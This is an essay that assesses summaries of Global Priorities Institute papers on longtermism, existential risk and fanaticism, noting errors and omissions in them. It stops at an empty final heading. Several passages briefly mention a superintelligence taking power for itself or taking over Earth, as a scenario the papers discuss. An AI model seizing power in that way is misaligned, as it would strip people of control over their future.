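# Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers on longtermism

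## The case for strong longtermism and the start of the summaries, 2018 to 2022

Longtermism is the view that our morally best options are often those with the best long-term consequences, over thousands or even millions of years. Much of the academic debate about it developed around the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an interdisciplinary research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good in impartial terms, and they and some outside scholars circulated their research as working papers. Most of these papers are hard to follow without some training in philosophy or economics. The institute also published short plain-language summaries of eighteen of them, going by the publication list in its *History of GPI*.

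GPI wanted the summaries to reach people outside academic philosophy, especially the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It said so in a note above Elliott Thornley's March 2022 summary of "The case for strong longtermism", a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Thornley had already written a popular chapter on the argument with Greaves and MacAskill, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Rhys Southan wrote other summaries, including one of "The paralysis argument", and summaries by Riley Harris had begun to appear by March 2023.

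According to the newsletter directory Reletter, Harris worked at GPI as a research assistant and later became a doctoral student at Oxford. The papers he summarised include MacAskill's "Are we living at the hinge of history?", on whether altruists should spend now or invest, and Tyler John and MacAskill's "Longtermist institutional reform", on how governments could take account of future generations. In September 2023 he announced *Million Year View*, a newsletter that summarises research on effective altruism and longtermism. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $65,000 to support his work on it.

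Most of the papers on longtermism that Harris summarised either build on Greaves and MacAskill's argument or challenge it. Greaves and MacAskill posted the first version of their paper in 2019 and a much revised version, which Thornley summarised, in June 2021. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) listed new definitions, more empirical detail, and new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism as the main changes. Those two objections now get the most attention. The paper came out in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

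### The thesis

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend two claims. The first, axiological strong longtermism, is that far-future effects are the most important factor in how good our options are. The second, deontic strong longtermism, is that these effects are the most important factor in what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill separate the claims because many moral theories deny that we must always do what is best.

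The precise version of the axiological claim has two clauses, both about the most important decisions that people and societies face today. Any option that is "near-best" overall, meaning close to the best, must also be near-best when only the far future counts, and it must do much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at some surprisingly distant point, say 100 years from the decision. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* referred to "a wide class of decision situations". The 2021 version argues only about a society or an individual deciding how to spend money on any cause, and about an individual choosing a career. Thornley mentions this restriction only when he reaches the deontic claim. He states the axiological claim as a thesis about "the value of our actions", so someone who read only his summary could easily think it covered most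 of what people do.

Greaves and MacAskill judge options by what the agent could know at the time. For most of the paper, they do this using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. They also provisionally assume that value is total welfare.

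The argument then compares N, the largest near-future benefit that any option offers, with F, the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future. Suppose F is ten times N. The best option must be worth at least F in total, and at most N of that can come from the near future, so at least nine tenths of F must come from the far future. (The argument for the clause about being near-best first excludes options that do net harm in the near future.) It remains to show that F is many times N.

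### The size of the future and how to affect it

The case for a large F starts from how many people there may be in the future. Mammal species last on average between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion. At ten billion people per century, a million years would hold 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives. But the argument depends on the expected number of lives, which long futures raise far more than short ones lower. A 50% chance of no future people halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred.

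Space settlement and digital sentience (conscious beings that run on computers) raise the expected number of future lives much further. Greaves and MacAskill take from the researcher Toby Newberry a scenario in which biological humans spread across the Milky Way and 10³⁶ people live. Even a 0.01% credence in it adds 10³² to the expected total, so the total depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that someone takes at all seriously. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They admit that a case based on this figure alone would depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no credence to digital minds or to life beyond Earth. In 2019 they had mostly used a single figure, 10¹⁵.

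A vast future bears on present choices only if what we do now can still affect it. According to "The case for strong longtermism", the expected effects of many decisions fade with time. The exception involves persistent states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Human extinction and human survival are both examples. If two such states differ in value and we can change the odds of ending up in one rather than the other, the effect lasts.

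They find two more persistent states that could result from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Such a system might take power for itself, or an authoritarian ruler might use it to entrench an ideology, and either arrangement could last as long as civilisation. This example avoids two objections to the far-future case for preventing extinction. On a person-affecting view of population ethics, roughly the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, an extinction that prevents future people from existing harms none of them, so most of that case disappears. With superintelligence, a large population may exist either way, and the outcome affects how well those people live. The same reply applies to people who expect the future to contain more bad than good.

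Thornley reports all of this accurately but leaves out an assumption that Greaves and MacAskill call near-essential, that a benefit does not count for less merely because it comes later. They concede that the argument fails with even a modest yearly discount on future welfare. At 1% a year, everything after the first century would carry little more than a third of the total weight, even if the future were infinitely long. Like Greaves and MacAskill, most moral philosophers reject such a discount, and so do many economists, though only 38% of economists did so in the survey they cite.

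### Asteroids, pandemics and AI against bednets

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for the most good that money can do in the near future. The nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill allow that other spending might do more good, but claim that even a much higher number of lives saved per $100 would leave their argument largely intact. They leave out any long-run effects of the nets.

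Asteroid detection is the best-documented example on the longtermist side. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. The paper assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that with warning, deflection and preparation would cut that risk by a twentieth. Together, these figures imply a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 12 million times $100. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, each $100 therefore saves about 300,000 lives in expectation. The assumptions come from Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*. Newberry also made a separate estimate assuming that asteroids pose no real threat of extinction.

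The Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996, did better because it came first. By 2012 it had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 for the survey and the paper's other examples.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴ lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
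| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-future benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, every longtermist option beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection loses to bednets by a factor of about 800 and pandemic preparedness falls just short. Among the options a donor could still fund, only AI beats bednets on that estimate, and it has the least evidence. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, well under the 1–10% it found typical of expert judgement, and estimates that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. It acknowledges that no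 hard quantitative evidence exists for the spending estimate. Its claim that the thesis holds even on the restricted estimate therefore depends on a judgement about AI spending. Thornley gives the asteroid and pandemic results only on the main estimate, where both options win by so much that this dependence is not apparent.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, credits Greaves and MacAskill with an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved by early asteroid detection, but that number is not in the 2021 working paper. The survey's cost works out at 20 cents per life on the low estimate and a tiny fraction of a cent on the main estimate. Thorstad may have mistaken the result for each $100 for the result for the whole survey, since dividing $71 million by 500 million lives gives 14 cents.

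In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad treats the survey as a case where longtermism may well be true and makes his own estimate of about $7 per life. He assumes 10¹³ future lives, one large impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact causes extinction, and a cost of $70 million. These inputs give about $42,000 per life, and the result is $7 only if the rarity of impacts is left out. With this correction, the survey does worse than bednets on his most cautious population figure but still far better on the larger ones.

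### From what is best to what we ought to do

Even if the axiological claim is true, a person might have no duty to act on it, since most non-consequentialists hold that we may favour our own projects and must not violate certain constraints even for a better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the stakes-sensitivity argument, which holds that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the choice violates no serious constraint. They hold that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. For example, someone who moves a donation from one charity to another breaks no promise and gives up little.

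The principle is modest enough to allow absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and it fits how people think about wartime, when they accept limits on ordinary freedoms. It helps least with the question of how large a sacrifice longtermism can demand, to which Greaves and MacAskill reply only that rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit. Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to very many people can add up to a duty, an objection that later papers develop. Others give less weight to benefits when our choice also determines who will exist to receive them. Greaves and MacAskill respond that climate policy also changes who will be born, and governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

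Thornley simplifies the stakes-sensitivity argument to a single premise with three conditions, which loses little. He does not report the objections to the argument.

### Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

The cluelessness objection is that we have no idea how our actions will affect the far future, even in expectation. Thornley lists the five versions the paper discusses and says the authors think none undermines their argument. He does not give their replies, which vary a good deal in strength.

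Two of them are fairly secure. Any trivial act, such as a shopping trip, will affect who is born centuries from now, but we have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel in expectation. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect and is more likely to achieve it than to backfire. Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds, is irrational, though it might seem to favour bednets. They add that an altruist who has it should care more about uncertainty over how the world goes than about uncertainty over her own contribution, and that work on extinction risk need not increase uncertainty over how the world goes.

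A harder case is the would-be longtermist of the Middle Ages, who would have missed the importance of science and might have backed the violent spread of Christianity instead. We may be missing something equally important. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" replies that an agent can set aside some probability for possibilities she has not thought of and still act rationally on the ones she has. This defends the agent's rationality but gives her little assurance that her efforts will do any good.

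The remaining two forms concern the numbers themselves. If so little evidence constrains the probabilities, the case for strong longtermism may only reflect Greaves and MacAskill's own guesses. They have some sympathy with this objection. Their example is someone who expects only 10¹⁴ future people, puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. For this person, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets are better. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of views unreasonable but acknowledge that the point is contentious. They are even less confident when the objector uses a range of probabilities instead of precise ones. Their conclusion lists cluelessness among the weakest points of their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the treatment of tiny probabilities. Thornley presents only the worry about tiny probabilities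 as especially pressing. He responds to uncertainty about the figures by repeating their suggestion that a society can pay for more research, or invest its money until it knows more.

The objection from tiny probabilities starts from a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Fanaticism means always preferring such gambles when the prize is large enough. Thornley gives the authors' two replies. The first is that theories which avoid fanaticism have implausible consequences of their own, as Hayden Wilkinson argues in a paper that Harris later summarised. The second is that the probabilities may not be small enough to cause trouble, since the authors estimate that spending $1 billion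 on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks.

This second reply works for a government or a very large foundation, but an individual who gives $10,000 at the same rate buys only a one-in-ten-billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill accept that few everyday decisions that seem sensible rest on such odds. They suspect that our intuitions about such small numbers are unreliable, and conclude only tentatively that the argument survives. Thornley keeps the word "tentatively" but drops the distinction between societies and individuals, although his readers were mostly individuals deciding how to use their own money and careers. Some of them raised the distinction in the comments on his post. One argued that longtermists do act fanatically, because each of them has only a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe.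 Another replied that by this reasoning voting is also fanatical, and asked why the probability should be measured person by person when many people are working towards the same end.

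## Two summaries on what longtermism rests on: the value of preventing extinction, and tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill assume that preventing extinction would secure a vast future, and that even a small chance of doing so is worth pursuing. Two of the papers Harris summarised examine these assumptions. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at GPI, argues that preventing extinction may be worth much less than longtermists think. Hayden Wilkinson, also a philosopher, defends acting on tiny chances of enormous gains.

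### "High risk, low reward"

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) addresses people who believe that this risk is high, around 20% this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argues that a higher risk often makes reducing it less valuable. He grants his opponents their use of expected value and total welfare, and disputes only their empirical assumptions.

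The model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Harris's summary, published in September 2023, describes it only in words. Suppose that each century of human existence has value v, that each carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + …, which adds up to v(1−r)/r. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it, so the action is worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever the level of risk.

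For example, at 20% risk the future is worth 4v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5v. At 2% risk the future is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5v. Both reductions add half the value of a century. One reader of the summary's forum copy thought that going from 20% to 10% should count for ten times as much as going from 2% to 1%. Harris replied that the larger reduction protects a shorter expected future, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

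Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of a century of human existence, but that is still a great deal. At ten billion lives per century and 20% risk, survival is worth 50 billion lives. With the 1 in 100,000 chance of success that Greaves and MacAskill gave it, $1 billion of AI safety spending then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice the figure for bednets, but far below the 100 lives per $100 in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. AI safety thus remains competitive in Thorstad's model, but is no longer far better than everything else. Thorstad similarly concludes that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, as one priority among several.

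Harris then lists three modifications to the model: a higher risk, lasting effects and growth in value. A higher risk is not really a modification, since r can already take any value. Thorstad instead considers a reduction in percentage points here, which Harris leaves out. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05v if it starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%. This is the simplest illustration of Thorstad's claim that prevention is worth more when risk is low.

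Harris reports that eliminating all risk forever would be worth more than anything else we could do, but that nobody is likely to manage it. Thorstad's less extreme cases are more surprising. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

Growth in value makes more difference. At 20% risk, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the value of each century rises in a straight line, and 4.5v if it rises with the square of time. Harris gives both figures in a footnote. Thorstad's appendix adds growth with the cube of time, as if humanity were spreading through space in all directions, which gives about 60v. He dismisses exponential growth because it could not continue forever, but if value grew by 1% a year for a thousand years and then levelled off, the same 10% cut would be worth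 about 260v. Thorstad has reasons to doubt growth on this scale, since demographers expect the population to shrink and greater wealth need not bring proportionally greater wellbeing. Still, the low values in his main text depend on slow growth as well as on high risk.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks his opponents' best option is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming risk is 20% per century during the perils and value does not grow.

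| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The values fall quickly from left to right because humanity has to survive the perils to benefit from what follows. At 20% risk per century, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64%. For 20 centuries it is about 1%, and for 50 it is roughly 1 in 70,000.

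Harris defines the time of perils as less than 50 centuries of elevated risk followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. Both numbers come from Thorstad, but he gives them as points by which the case for astronomical value has already collapsed. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that 40 centuries of peril followed by a 0.5% risk would be good enough. In the model, that makes the 10% cut worth 0.1v, the same as if the risk never fell at all. Longtermists need something closer to a few centuries and 0.01%. (Thorstad makes a slip here too. His text gives the value of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, where his table has 16.)

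Harris also includes rising value in the definition and calls the hypothesis a stronger assumption that combines the earlier modifications. A forum commenter, Larks, asked why it was not simply a different model. Larks had a point, because in Thorstad's calculation value stays constant and the action lowers only this century's risk.

Harris covers three arguments for expecting risk to fall. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague to assess and tries to make it precise. A united humanity would consider everyone's interests, but many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. More patient governments would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. But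 longtermists need the risk itself to fall by a factor of about 2,000, from 20% to 0.01%.

Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they move labour and research into safety, and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. And Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

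The remaining argument is that settling other planets would make us safer. It would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk by 2100. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

Harris omits an argument about AI that Larks thought most believers in the time of perils relied on. It holds that advanced AI might end the perils, because a system in control of civilisation could manage all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he limited his claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Harris reports, without any such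 limit, that Thorstad thinks it unlikely that we live in the time of perils. Thorstad made an equally strong claim in a guest post for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, but in the paper he says only that the hypothesis is not well supported.

The strongest reply comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In September 2022 he gave three reasons, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry: cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological threats, AI that shares human goals would block AI that does not, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman gives each prediction only a sentence. Another forum commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to remove nearly all risk forever, and pointed out that an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk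 would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

But even a small chance that Shulman is right casts doubt on Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%. The 10% cut in risk is then worth about 16v, or about 1,600v if the later risk is one in a million per century. To keep the value low, Thorstad needs to be nearly certain that there will never be lasting safety, and finding three arguments for it weak does not justify that much confidence.

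### "In defence of fanaticism"

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism. He defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism treat it as a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

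Fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value theory. Someone who maximises expected value will give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number above a billion. A fanatic only has to agree that some number would be large enough. Harris blurs the difference in his opening example, a choice between giving £1,500 to a malaria charity and giving it to a long-shot project to simulate human brains. He stipulates that the project has very high expected value and says that fanaticism favours it, but fanaticism alone does not settle the choice for any particular finite amount of value. A reader of another summary of Wilkinson's paper pointed out that this matters to longtermists because they have in mind a future of some particular size, and Wilkinson's arguments do not show that it is large enough.

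Harris presents the paper as three choices that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to make. In one, a person starts with 1 unit of value for certain and is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten billion and lowers the chance of winning by 0.00001 percentage points, so the first offers 10¹⁰ units at 99.99999% and the next 10²⁰ units at 99.99998%. (Harris misprints the second reduction as 0.0001%, which does not fit his own probabilities.) Every trade looks like an improvement. But after 9,999,999 of them, the person has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning a number of units about 100 million digits long, and otherwise gets nothing. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down some of these trades or deny that a series of improvements leaves a person better off.

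Harris's version is easier to follow than Wilkinson's but less persuasive. Harris subtracts the same amount from the chance each time, so his last trade halves it, from 0.00002% to 0.00001%. Wilkinson multiplies the chance by 0.999999 each time, so each trade lowers the chance by a millionth of its current value, and getting down to one in ten million takes about 16 million trades. Even so, Wilkinson accepts that critics might think refusing a trade somewhere along the way "a small price to pay". Harris does not mention that Wilkinson considers his later arguments stronger.

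Another choice concerns scale independence, the principle that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should not change which option is better. If saving one life for certain beats a 90% chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain beats a 90% chance of saving two million. Harris mistakenly reverses the preference in his example, where he says that someone who would save one life rather than two would also save two million rather than one million.

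A theory that puts an upper limit on how much any payoff can count gives up scale independence. Under such a theory, a gamble may be worth taking when the stakes are low, but not when every payoff is a million times larger. A theory that ignores all chances below some cutoff keeps scale independence, but is absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. A chance of sparing one person a headache would be better than a chance of saving everyone on Earth if the first were just above the cutoff and the second just below it. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule.

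The last choice involves events we cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how close the world already is to that limit. A donor might then need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt, a problem philosophers call the Egyptology objection. To avoid it, a theory must satisfy background independence, meaning that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes the ranking.

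Wilkinson shows that a theory which does this and still rejects fanaticism has a stranger problem. Suppose the theory implies that no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-million chance better than saving one life for certain. Suppose also that a donor's uncertainty about how much value the past contained spans a million lives or more, and that extreme values are not too unlikely. If the prize is large enough, the gamble is at least as likely as saving the one life to bring past and future value together to any given total, and for some totals it is more likely. The theory then implies that the gamble is better. Yet if the donor studied the past until no uncertainty remained, the theory would imply that the gamble was not better, whatever she had found. Wilkinson uses the ancient Indus Valley as the example and calls this the Indology objection.

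Harris describes the result correctly, but his footnote to it mistakenly repeats his note on the Egyptology objection, so readers don't learn that the result is called the Indology objection. The repeated note also implies that the Indology objection affects people who reject background independence, rather than those who accept it.

### Does the argument favour fanaticism?

Harris also leaves out Wilkinson's answers to objections to fanaticism. Some people find fanaticism simply absurd, and Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so a person who keeps taking long shots will probably never see one succeed. Wilkinson answers that the state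 of the world depends on many people's choices, and that if enough of them take such gambles, some will pay off. He admits that this answer is not decisive. It helps least with extinction, because everyone's efforts depend on the same event and do not average out.

Wilkinson concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease". This is true only if fanaticism avoids the problems its rivals have. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is also inconsistent with the general principle behind the Indology objection, which is that we should judge now as we know we would if we learned more.

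In one example, a lottery has prizes that get rarer and larger without end, so large that a fanatic prefers a ticket to any finite prize. She has a ticket and is offered the chance to pay a small fee to swap it for one in a separate but identical lottery. If she first learned what her own ticket had won, she would prefer the other ticket whatever the prize, even after paying the fee. But swapping before she knows would clearly be a mistake, because the tickets are equally good and she would lose the fee.

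Wilkinson has since defended a version of the Egyptology argument against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023). But if fanatics must also violate the principle behind the Indology objection, they cannot use that principle to show that their opponents are worse off. There is still a good case against rejecting a theory merely because it is fanatical, since the alternatives have strange consequences too. Greaves and MacAskill need little more than this to reply to the objection from tiny probabilities. But it is a weaker conclusion than Harris suggests when he reports that fanaticism is the best of the bad options.

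Harris does not connect the two papers, although Thorstad's makes Wilkinson's more important. Someone convinced by Thorstad might still think humanity has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching lasting safety. If the safe future would be large enough, that chance can restore the astronomical value of preventing extinction, but only for people willing to act on such a tiny probability. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to another of his papers, argues explicitly that the far future has some chance of containing infinite value and that, given fanaticism, this outweighs everything else. Thorstad anticipates this argument in a footnote and suggests that it may only strengthen worries about fanaticism. Someone who gives lasting safety a 10% chance needs Wilkinson's argument much less, at least when considering what a government or a large foundation should do.

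## The summary of "The scope of longtermism", December 2023

"High risk, low reward" and "In defence of fanaticism" are about how valuable it is to try to secure a vast future. *The scope of longtermism*, a working paper by Thorstad dated June 2021, is about how many decisions longtermism holds for. Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism for today's most important decisions, and some longtermists go much further. The philosopher Nick Beckstead extends it to decisions about global health, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks even the choice of a topic at dinner should serve far-future goals. Thorstad argues that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Harris's summary appeared on the EA Forum on 18 December 2023.

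### The thesis that Thorstad limits

Thorstad targets a narrower claim than longtermism as a whole, which he calls swamping axiological strong longtermism. This is the claim that in a wide class of decisions, the best option, judged by what the agent could know beforehand, is a "swamping longtermist option". An option is longtermist if its expected far-future benefit is close to the largest available, say at least 90% of it. It is swamping if that benefit exceeds the size of every option's expected near-future effect, whether good or bad. Benefits and effects are measured against doing nothing.

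An option can be longtermist even if its far-future benefits don't swamp its near-future ones. Suppose a donor expects one charity to do 10 units of good in the near future and 3 in the far future, and another to do 4 and 2. The first charity is best both overall and for the far future, but its 3 units of far-future good don't swamp its 10 units of near-future good. Some longtermists expect this convergence to be common, for instance because economic growth helps people both now and later. Thorstad sets convergence aside and concentrates on swamping because it would overturn more of our ordinary judgements, and because the step from what is best to what we ought to do relies on very high stakes.

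Harris informally states the thesis as the claim that in most decisions "expected long-term benefits outweigh all short-term effects". This describes swamping well enough, but he never distinguishes swamping from longtermism in general, so his readers cannot tell that longtermism might survive Thorstad's argument through convergence. He concludes that our best options will often be those with the best short-term effects, and presents this as a limit on longtermism, although longtermism is compatible with that conclusion.

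### Rapid diminution

Harris describes rapid diminution as a race between probability and value. The further ahead we look, the less likely an action is to have the effect we want, but the more lives that effect could improve. Suppose an effect is worth 1 unit in its first century and its value doubles every century it lasts. If the chance that it is still lasting falls to a third of its previous level each century, the expected contributions are 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on, which never add up to more than 3. If the chance falls only to 0.6 of its previous level, the contributions are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. Their total is about 26 after ten centuries and about 45,000 after fifty, and it grows without limit.

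Thorstad defines the race by the size of an effect, not by its distance in time. His example is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, on which the chance of saving more than fifty lives is below one in a million. The example does not isolate the effect of diminution, because any curve symmetric about zero has an expected value of zero if it has one at all, however slowly the chances of large effects fall. It also gives no reason to think that real actions follow such a curve. In the version accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Thorstad adds that he does not think they always do.

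The case for rapid diminution therefore depends on evidence that real effects fade. Thorstad takes this evidence from persistence studies, the field that looks for long-lasting effects of historical events. Harris reports his main example, that half a century after the bombing of Japanese and Vietnamese cities there was no detectable effect on population, poverty or consumption. Half a century cannot be right for Vietnam, because the study that Harris and Thorstad both cite, by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, came out in 2011, 38 years after American bombing there ended. In a talk on an earlier draft, Thorstad said "several decades", which is safer.

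Harris also omits a detail that limits what the evidence can show. According to Thorstad, the researchers found no significant differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas. This comparison cannot detect effects that both sets of areas share, such as the outcome of the war. In a new footnote in the accepted version, Thorstad concedes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended a major war and so had significant long-term effects. His most striking fact, that both cities regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, is also compatible with lasting damage. In the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), the commenter trammell pointed out that the bombing might have set the cities' growth back by ten years and that they might never have made up the difference.

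Some effects do seem to last. Harris gives one example in a footnote, the African slave trade, which may have lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest. He cites only the earlier of the two studies that Thorstad relies on. Thorstad adds that the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women, and that the Catholic Church may have spread the personality traits psychologists find typical of Western societies. Harris accurately reports Thorstad's three doubts about such findings: there are few of them, other explanations exist, and the events also had large short-term effects.

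The doubt about short-term effects matters most for Thorstad's thesis, but understanding it requires the definition of swamping. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people. Even if its effects have lasted for centuries, they may not outweigh the harm it did at the time, so it is a poor example of long-term effects swamping short-term ones. But nobody who traded slaves or introduced the plough was trying to improve the distant future. Evidence that accidental effects usually fade is less relevant to actions that people choose because their effects might last.

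### Washing out

Thorstad accepts that some actions have a real chance of changing the far future. His second argument is that we often cannot tell whether the change would be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms largely cancel in expectation. His example, which Harris leaves out, is the Roman sack of Carthage. It secured Rome's empire and changed the course of Western civilisation, but Thorstad thinks it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better.

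The argument starts from someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value and so treats a benefit and a harm of any given size as equally likely. Weak evidence should move her only a little from that starting point. In the accepted version's model, she should multiply her forecast by 1/(1 + N/U), where U is the variance in the action's value that she initially thought possible and N is the variance due to noise in her forecast. If N is 99 times U, she should count a forecast of a million lives saved as 10,000.

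In this model, noise shrinks a forecast but never reverses it. Harris goes further and suggests that we might take promising evidence as a sign that we have missed other evidence that the same act could devastate the future. Thorstad claims only that we could easily have received different evidence and made a different forecast. That is a reason to expect less from an action with apparent long-term benefits, but it is not a reason to expect no benefit at all.

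Harris gives all three of Thorstad's reasons to distrust long-range forecasts, but loses some nuance. On our track record, Harris says we have none over centuries and our ability to predict 20 or 30 years ahead is "not great". Thorstad calls the shorter-term record mixed, with reasonable accuracy in some areas, and says he knows of no studies over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields. Harris omits those fields from his main text, although one of them, astronomy, is the basis of Thorstad's exception.

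Another reason is that economists, risk analysts and other experts rarely make such forecasts, because they lack data and good theories and the systems are hard to predict. Harris reports this correctly. But experts can decline to publish a forecast without believing that nobody can make one, and Thorstad acknowledges in the accepted version that professional caution may explain part of their reluctance. He gave a more telling example in his talk. The charity evaluator GiveWell is sympathetic to longtermism and writes hundreds of pages on the effects of deworming and malaria programmes, yet does not try to estimate their effects over centuries.

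The remaining reason is that value depends on many things, including how many people are alive, how healthy and educated they are, and how long they live. A charity can predict fairly well how many malaria deaths its bednets will prevent. Predicting the nets' effects on population, economic growth and government health services is much harder, and combining these effects into one figure for the far future is harder still.

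A reader of Harris's forum copy asked whether Thorstad's argument was just the cluelessness objection. Both start from our ignorance of long-term effects, but cluelessness threatens our ability to compare even ordinary acts. If the long-term effects of such acts are small in expectation, as Thorstad argues, we can usually compare them by their short-term effects and be fairly confident in the answer. He calls this "familiar and comforting news", but Harris does not mention it.

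### Option unawareness

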